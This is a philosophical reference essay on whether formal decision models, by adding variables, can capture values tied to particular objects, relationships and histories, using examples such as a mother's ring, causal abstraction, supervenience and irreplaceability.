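# Can adding variables capture values about identity, relationships and history?

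## The reductionist reply and what would count as success

Much of what people value is particular. A person may care about this house, this friend, or whether a piece of land was acquired honestly, and may refuse a substitute that is as good in every measurable respect. Formal theories of decision describe the world as a list of variables, with a function that ranks the combinations of values those variables can take. It is not obvious that such a description can capture these concerns. Reductionists reply that it always can if the list of variables is long enough.

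A woman owns two gold rings that are physically identical, down to the scratches, but one of them belonged to her late mother. A model of her bedroom records each ring's shape, metal and position, with one ring in the left drawer and one in the right. If somebody swaps the rings overnight, the record stays the same, because each drawer still holds a ring of that shape and metal. The swap would matter to the owner, who would want to know about it before giving away the ring in the left drawer, but the model cannot represent the difference.

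Philosophers discuss such cases under the name of sentimental value. Gaïa Vu Ngoc gives a very similar example in *On Sentimental Value* (2025), on the blog of the American Philosophical Association. Her grandmother's necklace matters to her because it was her grandmother's, and the same necklace would not matter if she had found it in a shop. Drawing on the philosopher Guy Fletcher, she says an object can have sentimental value because a relative, friend, lover or pet owned, used, gave or received it. None of these facts is about the object's own make-up. Such objects also seem to have final value, meaning that people value them for their own sake and not merely as aids to memory. Such attachments are common. Vu Ngoc reports that when people say which three items they would save from a burning house, about a third of the answers are photographs, gifts, heirlooms and the like.

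Relationships and histories raise the same difficulty even when no heirloom is involved. Anna has promised Ben a lift to the hospital. If she drives a stranger there instead, she may do just as much good, but she breaks her promise to Ben, and a model that counts only patients delivered leaves that out. Or suppose two farmers hold neighbouring fields of the same size and soil. One bought hers from a willing seller, and the other inherited his from a grandfather who forged the deed. A register of present holdings lists both in the same way, though many people think only the first farmer is entitled to her field.

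### Variables, interventions and abstraction

A variable is a feature of a situation, such as a ring's weight or the drawer it lies in, that can take one of several values. A causal model is a set of variables with equations that specify how they depend on one another. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, divide the variables into exogenous ones, whose values come from outside the model, and endogenous ones, each of which has an equation. An intervention sets an endogenous variable to a chosen value by replacing its equation with that constant and leaving every other equation unchanged.

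Suppose the owner wants to post a ring. A detailed model might have four variables: G, the grams of gold in the ring; C, the grams of copper; S, the reading on the post office scale; and P, the postage. The goldsmith fixed G and C long ago. The scale adds them, so S = G + C, and the postage is 2 euros if S is at most 5 and 3 euros otherwise. Pressing a thumb on the scale intervenes on S. If this sets S to 9, the postage rises to 3 euros, but the amounts of gold and copper don't change.

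Merging G and C into one variable, the mass M = G + C, gives a coarse model with three variables, in which S = M and the rule for postage is unchanged. Setting G to 3 and C to 2 in the detailed model gives a reading of 5 and postage of 2. Setting G to 4 and C to 1 gives the same result, and so does setting M to 5 in the coarse model. The merger is harmless because the split between gold and copper doesn't affect anything else in the model. That changes if the fourth variable is the scrap price instead of the postage. At 60 euros per gram of gold, the ring with 3 grams of gold sells for 180 euros and the ring with 4 grams sells for 240. M is 5 for both, so no equation that takes only M as input can return both prices. Beckers and Halpern's general rule is that a sum can replace several variables only if all settings with the same sum lead to the same outcome.

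A causal abstraction is a mapping from a detailed model to a coarser one that passes this kind of check for every intervention of interest. Write L for the detailed model, H for the coarse one, u for the outside factors and i for an intervention. Let τ translate detailed states into coarse states, let τ′ do the same for the outside factors, and let ω translate interventions. The condition is

τ(L(u, i)) = H(τ′(u), ω(i)).

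The left side is the result of intervening in the detailed model and then translating, while the right side is the result of translating first and then intervening in the coarse model. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) gives the same account of what makes an abstraction faithful, and adds that the coarse model typically has far fewer variables.

The definition is relative to a list of interventions, and some interventions have no counterpart in the coarse model. Setting the gold to 3 grams and leaving the copper alone is one example, since the mass still depends on the copper. Beckers and Halpern meet the same problem in an example where an analyst sorts 99 voters into three blocs of 33. The coarse model can represent the effect of a campaign advertisement, but it is unclear what it should do with an intervention that forces voter 3 to vote yes. If the list is short enough,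 the condition is almost empty. Beckers and Halpern show that, under an earlier and looser definition by Rubenstein and colleagues, two unrelated models can each count as a transformation of the other if no real interventions and only one setting of the outside factors are allowed.

Their definition also requires that every coarse state correspond to at least one detailed state. Without that requirement, one could take a model, add a switch that nothing in the original can turn off, and present the larger model as an abstraction of the smaller. This matters for attempts to capture a value by adding variables, because a well-formed variable can still stand for nothing. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, find no consensus among specialists on which of several related notions of abstraction suits which situation.

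The last piece is the utility function, which assigns a number to each combination of values of the variables, giving higher numbers to combinations the agent prefers. Its inputs need not be things the agent can observe. *The Pointers Problem*, an essay on how an AI system could learn what people want, stresses that people care about the actual state of the world, not their estimate of it. If a jeweller secretly replaces the mother's ring with the copy and the owner never finds out, she has still lost something by her own standards. Her utility function depends on which ring is in the drawer, whatever she believes.

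A set of variables captures a value when the value is a function of those variables. A woman's attachment to her mother's ring is not a function of the ring's shape, metal and position, so those variables do not capture it.

### The argument from supervenience

The reductionist reply rests on supervenience. One class of properties supervenes on another when things cannot differ in the first without also differing in the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) illustrates this with a forger who copies El Greco's *A View of Toledo* down to the last molecule of pigment. The copy must have the same shapes and colours as the original, because these supervene on the arrangement of molecules, but it can differ in price and painter, which do not supervene on that arrangement.

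1. Value supervenes on the facts: no two possible situations differ in value without differing in some fact.
2. Suppose a set of variables fails to absorb a value. Then two situations agree on every variable and differ in value.
3. By the first premise, these situations also differ in some fact, which the variables leave out.
4. Add a variable for that fact, and do the same for every other such pair. The value is then a function of the enlarged set.

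The first premise is hard to deny outright. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* supports it with the example of a bank manager who wrongfully embezzles a client's money. If a second embezzlement were exactly like the first, including the sum, the method, the trust that the manager betrayed and all the consequences, it seems impossible that it could be right. The inference from this premise to "a function of the facts" is also sound. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Determination* explains, saying that there can be no difference at the higher level without a difference at the lower level is the same as saying that sameness at the lower level guarantees sameness at the higher level, which is what it means for one thing to be a function of another.

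The premise leaves open which facts form the base on which value depends. The internal physical facts about the two rings are not enough, for the same reason that the molecules of the forgery are not enough to fix who painted it. The base must at least include the rings' pasts and their relations to people. Philosophers have found it surprisingly hard to settle what else it should include. If the base consists of natural facts, two situations might still differ in value because of what supernatural beings do, if such beings are possible. If it consists of all non-ethical facts, the premise conflicts with the view that goodness simply is pleasantness. On that view pleasantness is itself an ethical property, so two situations could differ in value without any non-ethical difference. Including every property in the base avoids both problems, but in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's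 entry on ethics, this "purchases plausibility at the price of triviality".

Most properties are repeatable, meaning that more than one possible thing can have them, but identity is not. Any number of rings could have belonged to the owner's mother, but only one can be this very ring. The same entry, citing the philosopher Emad Atiq, describes it as plausible that ethical properties supervene on repeatable ones. If the owner's attachment works like that, a sufficiently full account of what happened to each ring will capture it. If she would still care which ring was which when the two had exactly matching pasts, the base must also include a non-repeatable fact.

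The reply also depends on how strong the "cannot" is. Under weak supervenience, two things in the same possible world that share all their facts also share their value, but the rule linking facts to value may differ between worlds. Rightness could go with happiness in one world and with Kant's categorical imperative in another. A utility function has to apply one rule to all the situations an agent compares, so the reply needs strong supervenience, under which the rule is the same in every world. This is a modest demand for a single agent, because the owner judges every situation, actual or imagined, by the attachments she has now, which fixes one rule.

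Step 4 may require several new variables, though informal versions of the argument often assume that one is enough. Different pairs of situations may differ in different facts, and the value may depend on a combination of facts. Perhaps the ring is precious only if it was the mother's and she gave it willingly, so neither fact alone makes it precious. The step still works when the number of situations is finite. Suppose we start with a description that puts all N situations in one group. Whenever a group contains two situations of different value, we add a yes-or-no variable for one fact on which they differ. Each addition splits at least one group, and there can never be more than N groups, so the process ends after at most N − 1 additions. Any two situations with the same description then have the same value. However, N is the number of possible situations, which may be astronomically large,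 and the proof doesn't guarantee that the process will stop early.

### One variable for the whole of history

We can avoid the pairwise search by adding a single variable that records the entire history of the world, including which ring is which at every moment. Two situations with the same history are the same situation, so they cannot differ in value. The utility function can then be a table that assigns a number to each possible history. This works for values of any kind and for any number of situations, even infinitely many.

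A table that assigns a number to each history succeeds because it places no restrictions on the value. It can record the owner's attachment to the ring, her shoe size, or numbers drawn from a hat and assigned to histories at random. Because it works equally well for all three, its success doesn't show how the owner's attachment depends on the facts.

A debate about AI offers a close parallel. Some writers argue that advanced AI systems will tend to have coherent preferences, and draw conclusions from this about how such systems will behave. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* replies that coherence is consistent with any behaviour, because an agent's utility function could rate its actual history above every other. If that history scores one and all others score zero, the agent has maximised its utility whatever it did.

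The limiting case therefore establishes only that some set of variables absorbs the value. Supervenience could not have established more, because it is a claim about covariation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's general entry states that supervenience does not by itself provide a reduction or an explanation. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Supervenience* describes a long-standing worry that it may merely indicate that one thing determines another, without being that determination. A reductionist can accept all this and insist that the only dispute was whether such a set of variables exists. That position is consistent, and it defeats the claim that no description could ever capture the value of the ring, but it doesn't help someone who has to write down the model.

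### Five tests

Whether adding variables works as a method therefore depends on the particular encoding, which is the rule that assigns a value to an added variable in each detailed situation. The literature has no standard list of requirements for judging encodings, so the rest of this reference uses five tests of its own, some of which adapt ideas from work on causal abstraction.

*Fidelity* requires that situations with the same encoding have the same value. The simplest encoding for the rings is a yes-or-no variable for whether a ring ever belonged to the owner's mother. This separates the two rings in the drawers, but it may fail if, for instance, the mother also bought a third ring, disliked it and returned it the next day, and the owner cares nothing for that one. Fidelity does allow two situations of equal value to have different encodings.

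*Manipulability* requires that the new variables have a clear meaning under intervention. *But Where do the Variables of my Causal Model come from?*, an essay that explains the work of Rubenstein and colleagues, offers a good criterion: a coarse variable is sound if its effects are the same however one brings its value about in the detailed model. The ring variable might not meet this criterion. To set it to "yes" for the shop-bought ring, one could imagine a different past in which the mother wore that ring, swap the two rings, or forge a letter in her handwriting. Only the first gives that ring the required past, and nobody can carry it out. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) proposes a remedy for ambiguous interventions like this. It treats the coarse intervention as a random choice among the detailed interventions that match it, weighted by how probable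 each is in the circumstances. This restores a definite answer, but one that depends on the probabilities. A coarse model can also fail by degrees, and *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) derives from the consistency condition a measure of how far a model falls short of being a valid abstraction.

*Economy* requires the encoding to be far smaller than the full history. Without this test, the table of all histories would count as a solution. There is no natural cut-off for size, and the most important consideration is how the encoding grows as the history gets longer and includes more objects. For the rings, assessing that growth requires counting states, which belongs with the treatment of history variables.

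*Independence* requires that one can state the encoding without already knowing each verdict. Supervenience is reflexive, meaning that every class of properties supervenes on itself, so value supervenes on value. One could therefore add a variable called "precious", set it to "yes" exactly when the owner treasures the ring, and pass the tests of fidelity and economy with a single bit. Such a variable only repeats the judgement it was meant to account for. The same fault can enter less visibly. Vu Ngoc cites a proposal by the philosopher Levi Tenen that we have reason to value an object for its own sake when the reason comes from warranted love or admiration for the person connected with it. An encoding built on that proposal needs a variable for whether the love is warranted, and it is doubtful that anyone could fill in that variable without making a further judgement of value. (Vu Ngoc has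 a different objection, which is that the proposal denies sentimental value to the treasured belongings of somebody who loves unwisely.)

*Durability* requires that the encoding survive changes to the agent's world model, the set of objects, variables and laws the agent uses to describe the world and revises as it learns. *The Pointers Problem* gives an extreme case, in which a person values the happiness of ghosts but the world contains no ghosts, so nothing in it corresponds to that variable. Rings are less likely than ghosts to drop out of a world model, but "the same ring as before" is still part of someone's world model, and a physics that describes only fields may have no variable for it.

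The tests conflict. The whole-history variable has perfect fidelity and needs no verdicts in advance, but it fails on economy as badly as any variable could. Setting it from outside is unambiguous but useless, since the only possible intervention is to replace the entire world. Even its durability is doubtful, because someone has to write the history in the vocabulary of a particular world model. The variable "precious" is as small as a variable can be but fails on independence. A practical encoding has to fall between the two, and finding one begins with the facts on which the owner's attachment depends.

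## Finding out which facts a value depends on

The owner of the ring may not know exactly what she cares about. "It was my mother's" could mean that her mother wore it, that her mother chose to give it to her, or that she wants this ring and no other. Each reading needs a different variable. One way to separate them is to change one fact, in imagination if necessary, while holding the others fixed, and see whether her judgement changes.

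### The duplicate, history and relation tests

The duplicate test replaces an individual with another that has all the same qualities, for example by swapping the ring for a perfect copy. In *Irreplaceability and Unique Value*, Grau applies the test to a friend. She leaves for a planet exactly like Earth, where she will pursue the same plans with the same success, and an exact physical and psychological replica takes over her life here. Grau expects most people to find this disturbing. He then imagines that a replica replaces you instead, and if your friend didn't mind, you would wonder whether she had ever loved you.

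The history test changes an object's past but keeps the object itself the same. Suppose the ring in the drawer was in a shop until after the mother's death, and a cousin then put it among the mother's things by mistake. It is still the ring its owner has had for ten years, with the same scratches. If it would matter less to her with this history, its past was part of what she valued.

The relation test keeps the same object with the same past, but changes its relations to other things. The philosopher Monroe Beardsley pointed out that the post office could destroy a rare stamp's value by printing a few hundred million more, without touching the stamp itself. *A Distinction in Value* (Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, 1999) discusses his example. For the ring, one could suppose that twenty more of the mother's rings turn up in an attic.

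It is hard to change only one fact at a time. A copy that a goldsmith made this morning is a different object with a different past, so an owner who refuses it may be objecting to either difference. Grau gives the example of Jimi Hendrix's guitars. One collector wants the guitar that Hendrix played at Woodstock, while another would be happy with any guitar he played. The duplicate test can't distinguish between them because both would refuse a new replica, but only the second would accept a different guitar that Hendrix played. Differences like this can be found by trying several substitutes that have progressively more in common with the original.

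| Substitute for the mother's ring | What it has in common with the ring | What follows if the owner finds it just as good |
|---|---|---|
| A perfect copy made today | Metal, shape and scratches | Neither its past nor its identity matters to her |
| Another ring that her mother wore | A past with her mother | Any ring with that kind of past will do |
| A twin that her mother bought, wore and gave away on the same occasions | Make-up and, as nearly as possible, its whole past | It doesn't matter which of the two she has |

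Only an owner who refuses the twin needs a variable for identity itself, and even then she may be reacting to some small difference between the two pasts, since no real pair of rings matches exactly. (What makes a ring the same ring over time is a further problem, which belongs with identity links.)

### How the tests can mislead

A subject may refuse a duplicate because she doubts that it is perfect, and telling her that it is perfect may not remove the doubt. A better control is to put an ordinary object, such as her stapler, through the same procedure. If she distrusts copying in general, she should refuse that copy too.

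Bruce Hood and Paul Bloom made a comparison of this kind with young children in *Children Prefer Certain Individuals over Perfect Duplicates* (2008). A conjuring trick made it look as though a machine could copy real objects exactly. Children were less willing to accept a copy in place of an attachment object, such as a blanket they slept with, than in place of a favourite toy. In a second study, children often valued something that had belonged to Queen Elizabeth II above an identical copy, but they didn't favour the original when it was another kind of valuable object. General distrust of the machine doesn't easily explain these differences, though it may explain some of the first, since a child with more to lose has more reason to worry about a small chance of a bad copy. Neither study separates identity from history, because the copy lacked both the original's identity and its past.

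Copying can also change what is being tested. Duplicating a one-off stamp makes it one of a pair, so a collector who objects may be objecting to the loss of rarity. Her answer should be compared with the one she gives when the original burns as the copy appears, so that there is still only one stamp.

Social pressure may also distort answers about replacing people. Grau treats indifference to a friend's replacement as a kind of insult. If he is right, subjects have a motive to report distress whether or not they would feel it. Researchers could instead ask about a swap that nobody ever discovers, but subjects may find that hard to imagine honestly.

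The history test has a subtler fault. If the mother had never worn the ring, her daughter would probably never have grown attached to it, so she wouldn't miss it. But we can't infer from this what she values now. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen distinguish the features on which a value depends from whatever makes those features important. In chess, whether a move is legal depends on the position on the board. Human conventions are the reason the position settles this, but they are not part of the position. Similarly, the daughter's attachment may be the reason the ring's past matters without being one of the facts for which she values the ring. The test should therefore be whether the actual daughter, with her present attachments, values the two pasts differently.

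Finally, a value can depend on two facts when either would be enough to support it. Suppose the ring is precious to her because her mother wore it and also because her late husband had it engraved, and either reason would be enough. Removing one fact at a time leaves her judgement unchanged, so an experimenter could wrongly conclude that neither fact matters. Ruling this out requires testing combinations. For ten yes-or-no facts, changing one at a time from a fixed starting point takes 11 situations, while covering every combination takes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which is too many to ask one person about. In practice, the tests can show that a fact matters, but they are much weaker evidence that it doesn't.

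### Can a thing be valuable for its own sake because of its relations?

Some philosophers would say that the duplicate test has a known answer for intrinsic value. In *The Conception of Intrinsic Value*, Moore (1922) defined a value as intrinsic if its presence and degree in a thing depend solely on that thing's intrinsic nature. A thing therefore cannot have intrinsic value in one set of circumstances and lack it in another, and anything exactly like it must have the same value to the same degree. Moore added that merely being two things rather than one does not count as a difference in nature, so a perfect copy of the ring has exactly the same intrinsic value as the original.

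Intrinsic value is comparatively easy to capture, because variables for a thing's internal make-up are enough. But Moore didn't think that every objective value is intrinsic. He imagined someone who defines "better" as "more favoured by evolution". Which of two types evolution favours is a matter of fact, yet it can change with the climate. Similarly, the ring's importance might depend on its circumstances without being a matter of opinion.

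Moore's successors often assumed that what is valuable for its own sake must be valuable because of its internal properties. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen argue against this. They count a thing's relations to its own parts as internal, so a car's having four seats is an internal property.

1. People value a dress of Princess Diana's because it belonged to her, which is a relation to something outside the dress.
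2. They need not value it as a means to anything. A wish to feel connected to Diana may explain how they came to value it, but someone who idolises her does not simply find the dress useful. Similarly, an untouched wilderness would keep its value for us even if we could never visit it.
3. So the dress has final value because of a relation.
4. One might try to move the value from the dress to a state of affairs, namely that a dress which belonged to Diana exists. The relation is internal to that state, so Moore's picture would survive. But this gets the explanation backwards, because if the existence of the wilderness is valuable, that is because the wilderness is.
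5. The main motive for the move is the idea that to value something is to prefer or promote it, and people prefer and promote states. They also cherish, protect and admire, however, and what they cherish is the dress.

The two philosophers add that it is hard to say which state has the value. The state could be that the dress exists, that it goes on existing, or that nobody wilfully destroys it. Someone can also treasure the dress without thinking that the world is better for containing it. In *Tropic of value* (2003), they reply to critics and consider whether tropes could have the value instead. A trope is a particular instance of a property, such as the whiteness of one sheet of paper. They allow that tropes can have final value, but they don't accept that the value of things reduces to the value of tropes.

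The opposing view has a long history. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002), W. D. Ross would place the value of a beautifully enamelled frying pan in the fact that it plays a certain role in our lives. The pan itself then has value only through its relation to that fact. Supporters of translating the value of things into the value of facts think this brings order to the subject and makes values easier to add up, while opponents think it distorts the subject.

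*Two Concepts of Intrinsic Value* (Bradley, 2006) offers defenders of states a similar reply about the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. They can say that the value belongs to the state of affairs that the pen was used for this. Bradley also argues against the claim that states get their value from the things in them. Jane could be mildly happy for ten seconds, extremely happy for ten years, or extremely unhappy for ten years. She is equally a part of all three states, so if they got their value from her, it is hard to see why the second should be better than the first, or why the third should not be good as well.

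This is a good objection to the simplest version of step 4. A more careful version could hold that Jane's worth is the reason her welfare counts, while her welfare determines how good each state is. Bradley accepts roughly this connection but denies that it derives one value from the other. He thinks the two camps are using different concepts of value. One applies to states and comes in degrees, and we use it to rank worlds, lives and outcomes. The other applies to people and perhaps things, and we use it to work out how we ought to treat them.

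Fortunately, the reductionist reply does not have to settle this dispute. It is easy to confuse two claims:

- Facts about relations and history fix the value.
- States of affairs are what we value.

Absorption needs only the first claim. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen reject the second, but their own account of the dress relies on the first, since they say its value depends on its having belonged to Diana. A daughter can love the ring itself rather than any state of affairs, while how much a situation matters to her is still a function of what is in the drawer and where it came from. The inputs to a utility function need only model good things, and the encyclopedia entry reports that the philosopher Miles Tucker holds that abstract states can do this without being good themselves.

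The entry also distinguishes value that depends on a fact from value that derives from the value of something else. A pleasant experience may be good because it is pleasant, without being a means to any further good. Likewise, the ring may be valuable because her mother wore it, without being a means to anything else.

Jonathan Dancy poses a more serious challenge to absorption. He is a particularist, which means he doubts that moral and evaluative judgements follow general rules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that the facts a thing's value depends on may be too open-ended to generalise about, and that a feature that makes something good in one context may make it bad in another. Value could still be a function of all the facts, but if Dancy is right, no short list of variables will capture it, and an encoding that passes every test today may fail in the next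 unfamiliar case.

### Irreplaceability

The value of a loved person looks like the hardest case for the reductionist. Grau thinks we can love a person and not just the person's qualities. Pascal had argued that we love only qualities, since a man who loves a woman for her beauty will stop when smallpox destroys it, and it makes no sense to love a soul regardless of what it is like. Grau thinks we don't have to choose between loving qualities and loving a soul apart from them. He borrows Saul Kripke's remark that a table is a thing that has qualities, not a bundle of qualities or a featureless something behind them. We can love a person in the same way, and the duplicate test suggests that we do.

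It follows that no list of a friend's qualities, however long, captures what she means to you, though other facts might. Grau goes on to say that what makes two people irreplaceable to each other is the history they share, especially what they have done together, because nobody else can have that history. On this view, variables for wit and kindness aren't enough, but it leaves room for the reductionist to add variables for shared history, provided that the model also identifies which person now is the one who was there.

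Bradford (2024), in *Irreplaceable Value*, gives the most systematic account. She proposes that a value is irreplaceable when it rests on properties that nothing new can acquire. Many frescoes have the property of having been painted by Michelangelo, but no new fresco can acquire it. Even a dirty penny has such a property, because no other penny can repeat its path through space and time, so Bradford also requires the unrepeatable property to be central to what makes the thing good. The dust in a cloud has its own unrepeatable history, but other dust would have made the sunset just as beautiful. But if the grime on an early nineteenth-century chair had built up in the past few years, the patina would be fake and the chair would be less valuable. Bradford leaves open how central a property has to be.

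Her account also helps with the size of the encoding. If "Michelangelo painted it", "it belonged to Fred Astaire" and "it came from the Titanic" were all basic sources of value, the list would run to millions. Bradford therefore puts a more general property between the historical fact and the value. A table is valuable because it is antique, and antique because someone made it in the seventeenth century. More things become antique all the time, even though no more can be made in the seventeenth century. In a model, the utility function could take a handful of general variables such as "antique" or "work of great talent", and separate rules would work these out from the historical details. This would make the utility function much simpler, although someone would still have to write the rules.

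Bradford limits her account to impersonal value, the kind that gives everyone a reason to protect a Shakespeare folio. A child's drawing on the refrigerator gives only the people who love the child a reason to protect it, and the mother's ring is more like the drawing. Bradford also doubts that her account fully explains the worth of persons, which seems to be the same for everyone and to belong to them necessarily, whereas a painting could have had a different history.

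Matthes (2013), in *History, Value, and Irreplaceability*, questions the link between history and irreplaceability. On his definition, an object is irreplaceable if and only if no candidate substitute would be valuable in the same way. A stolen umbrella had its own history, but its owner is perfectly happy with a new one, so having a history is not enough to make an object irreplaceable. Even some things with a valuable history have substitutes. If two Andy Warhol silkscreens from one series are valuable in precisely the same way, either can replace the other, though burning one would still be very bad. According to Matthes, historical value is distinctive because it connects us with a past we could not otherwise reach.

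In *Uniqueness, Intrinsic Value, and Reasons*, Bradford objects to the Warhol example. A collector can replace the lost print, but the world cannot, because nobody can make another Warhol. The disagreement seems to be mostly about what "replace" means. Matthes's definition lets an existing object serve as a substitute, while Bradford asks whether anything new could make up for the loss. This affects which variables the model needs. For the collector, it only has to record whether a print from the series is on the wall, while for Bradford's purposes it must also count how many such prints are left. In both cases, the model can leave out which print is which.

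Matthes quotes the political philosopher G. A. Cohen on an eraser that he kept for his whole career and would not have exchanged for one of the same shape and dingy colour: "I want my eraser, with its history." Cohen calls this personal valuing, because it rests on the thing's relation to him. He also defends particular valuing, in which a person values something as the particular valuable thing it is, whatever its relation to her. Cohen argues against any theory on which things matter only for the value they contain. On such a theory, an equally valuable replacement is just as good, and once it arrives there is no reason to regret the loss. A conservative in Cohen's sense will even accept less value overall to keep valuable things that already exist.

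Suppose a gallery can exchange painting X for an equally good painting Y. A conservative of Cohen's kind would keep X, but if the gallery had started with Y, he would keep Y. A utility function that depends only on which painting hangs on the wall at the end would have to rank X above Y and also Y above X, which is impossible. Adding a variable for whether the painting on the wall is the one that hung there before removes the contradiction, because the function can rank "kept" above "exchanged" in both cases. This variable is an identity link, and variables for the paintings' qualities or number could not replace it.

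Matthes argues that, without further justification, Cohen's view is an unwarranted bias in favour of certain things. He may be right, but that is an objection to holding the value, and a model of what somebody values has to include their biases, even unwarranted ones.

### Cherishing, respecting and the utility function

Cherishing the ring may not be a way of ranking situations, but it affects the owner's choices. She pays to have the ring repaired, refuses to exchange it and goes back for it in a fire, and each time she chooses one situation over another. A utility function can represent those choices whatever attitude lies behind them, though it leaves out the feeling, which may be the most important part of valuing the ring.

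Bradford argues that we should preserve irreplaceable things rather than promote them by making more, so her discussion of Stradivarius violins is a useful test. About 650 of the violins survive. She writes that she would take a bullet for the last one, but perhaps not for any one of several. She suggests that the strength of the reason to protect a violin is roughly inversely proportional to the number left. She does not think that rarity adds to a violin's value, because we would then have some reason to destroy all but one, and she thinks we have none.

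An ordinary utility function can reproduce this pattern. Let the utility of having n violins be

U(n) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n.

Losing one violin when n are left then lowers U by 1/n. Losing the last lowers it by 1, and losing one of 650 by about 0.0015. U is about 7.05 for all 650, and destroying a violin always lowers it, so rarity is never a reason to destroy one. Bradford would not accept U as a measure of how much value the violins contain, because she treats how irreplaceable a value is as separate from its amount. She also says the true curve is probably not exactly this one. Still, the function gives the right choices, which is all that absorption requires.

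Respect is harder to capture. The function U ranks smashing one violin above refusing to, if that is the only way to stop a vandal from smashing two. Someone who respects the instruments may still refuse. We could add a variable for who does the smashing, with a large penalty if she does it herself. She would then refuse to smash one violin to stop the vandal, but under the same function she should smash one today if this prevented her from smashing two tomorrow. To rule that out too, the penalty has to apply only to what she does now, so we need a different function at each moment of choice. We can keep making such additions, but each is made to fit one of her refusals and does little to explain it.

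Some people hold that certain goods cannot be ranked against each other, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. A utility function cannot represent this, however many variables are added, because its outputs are numbers, and of any two numbers either one is larger or they are equal.

Irreplaceability alone does not create this problem. Matthes notes that the owner of an irreplaceable artwork might still have reason to sell it. Bradford imagines a demon who will destroy a mediocre but irreplaceable painting by Thomas Kinkade unless you live on thin gruel for the rest of your life, and she thinks you should let the painting go. She considers the gruel a more serious option if the painting is Monet's *Water Lilies*. Ranking persons is much more doubtful. Bradford suggests that their worth may not be measurable at all, and Bradley observes that philosophers in Kant's tradition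 usually deny that one person can have more worth than another.

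## Adding variables for relations

Anna has A thousand euros in savings and Ben has B thousand. Their friend Clara would like them to be equally well off, so the natural variable to add for her is the gap, D = A − B. If A is 10 and B is 4, the gap is 6, and Clara would prefer 0.

The gap, D, can be calculated from A and B, so Clara's value was already a function of A and B, and D only makes that function easier to write. A relation such as Anna's promise to drive Ben to the hospital doesn't follow from their savings, so it needs its own variable. The gap is therefore the easier case for fidelity, but it is the harder one for manipulability because only two of the three variables A, B and D can vary freely.

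### Why three variables cannot all be set

A standard causal model lets us intervene on any combination of its variables. We could therefore set A to 10, B to 4 and D to 1, even though D is the difference between A and B and would have to be 6. Woodward, in *Downward Causation and Levels*, excludes such cases with a requirement he calls independent fixability. It must be possible to set each variable to any of its values while separate interventions set the others to any of theirs. A combination that causal laws rule out may still count as possible, but one ruled out by logic, mathematics or the meanings of words does not, so A, B and D fail the requirement. Woodward also applies it to the philosopher David Lewis's example of saying "hello" and saying "hello" loudly. Nobody can do the second without doing the first, so the two are not distinct enough for one to cause the other.

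To find out whether the gap makes Ben resentful, apart from his own lack of money, a researcher would normally change D while holding A and B constant, but D cannot change unless A or B does. Philosophers of mind face a related difficulty with the argument that mental states cannot cause anything because brain states already cause everything that mental states seem to cause. Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, contends that standard versions of this argument rest on mistaken assumptions about what to hold fixed when one variable supervenes on others.

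One remedy is to leave a variable out. Casini (2021) points out that a variable can be ill-defined in one set and well-defined in another. If we count debts as negative savings, A and D together satisfy Woodward's requirement, and so do B and D. But the same intervention means different things in the two sets. In a model with A and D, setting the gap to 2 while A stays at 10 means that Ben has 8. In a model with B and D, setting the gap to 2 while B stays at 4 means that Anna has 6. Whoever chooses the variables therefore decides whether narrowing the gap makes Ben richer or Anna poorer, and may not notice having done so.

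Relational variables don't always cause this trouble. Woodward discusses a monkey's rank in his troop, which is a relation to the other monkeys. Researchers can raise a low-ranking monkey's status by moving him to a less competitive troop, and his serotonin level should then rise. They can also raise his serotonin with a drug, and he climbs the hierarchy. Because researchers can set rank and serotonin separately, a model can include either as a cause of the other. In a model with a rank for every monkey in the troop, they could not set each rank separately, because two monkeys cannot both hold second place outright.

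### Ambiguous manipulation

Even when D is the only one of the three variables in a model, an instruction to change it may be incomplete. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, use a simplified example about cholesterol to explain why. Total cholesterol is the sum of HDL, which protects against heart disease, and LDL, which causes it. Each is either low or high. The total is low if both are low, high if both are high, and medium otherwise. The table gives invented probabilities of heart disease for two versions of the example.

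| HDL | LDL | Total | Risk if the two kinds act differently | Risk if only the total matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 | 0.8 |

In the first version, a doctor who sets a patient's total cholesterol to medium might produce a heart disease risk of 10% or 80%, depending on whether HDL or LDL is high. Spirtes and Scheines call such a manipulation ambiguous. In their imagined population, 20% of people have high HDL and 40% have high LDL, independently of each other, which makes the overall risk about 48%. Setting the total to medium could therefore lower or raise the risk. Among people who already have a medium total, about 61% have heart disease, but this figure is an average over the two groups and doesn't predict the result of either treatment.

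Spirtes and Scheines consider several ways to say what a medium total does. One could report the whole range of possible results, assign probabilities to the different ways of reaching the total, or say that the information is insufficient. Reporting one possible result as if it were the only one would be misleading. They warn that a randomised trial would do this, because it would measure the effect of whatever diet or drug the researchers happened to use, and the data would not show that another drug with the same effect on the total could give the opposite result.

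In the second version, both ways of reaching a medium total give a 30% risk, so the manipulation has a determinate effect on heart disease. It still has no determinate effect on another disease in the example, which depends only on HDL. Dong (2022), in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, concludes generally that we can call an intervention well-defined only relative to the effect we are interested in.

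The instruction "reduce the gap to 2" is ambiguous in the same way. Suppose Clara cares about how much Anna and Ben have as well as how equal they are, and scores each situation as

A + B − ½|D|.

| Way of reaching a gap of 2 | A | B | Clara's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Starting point, with a gap of 6) | 10 | 4 | 11 |
| Take 4 from Anna and destroy it | 6 | 4 | 9 |
| Transfer 2 from Anna to Ben | 8 | 6 | 13 |
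| Give Ben 4 from elsewhere | 10 | 8 | 17 |

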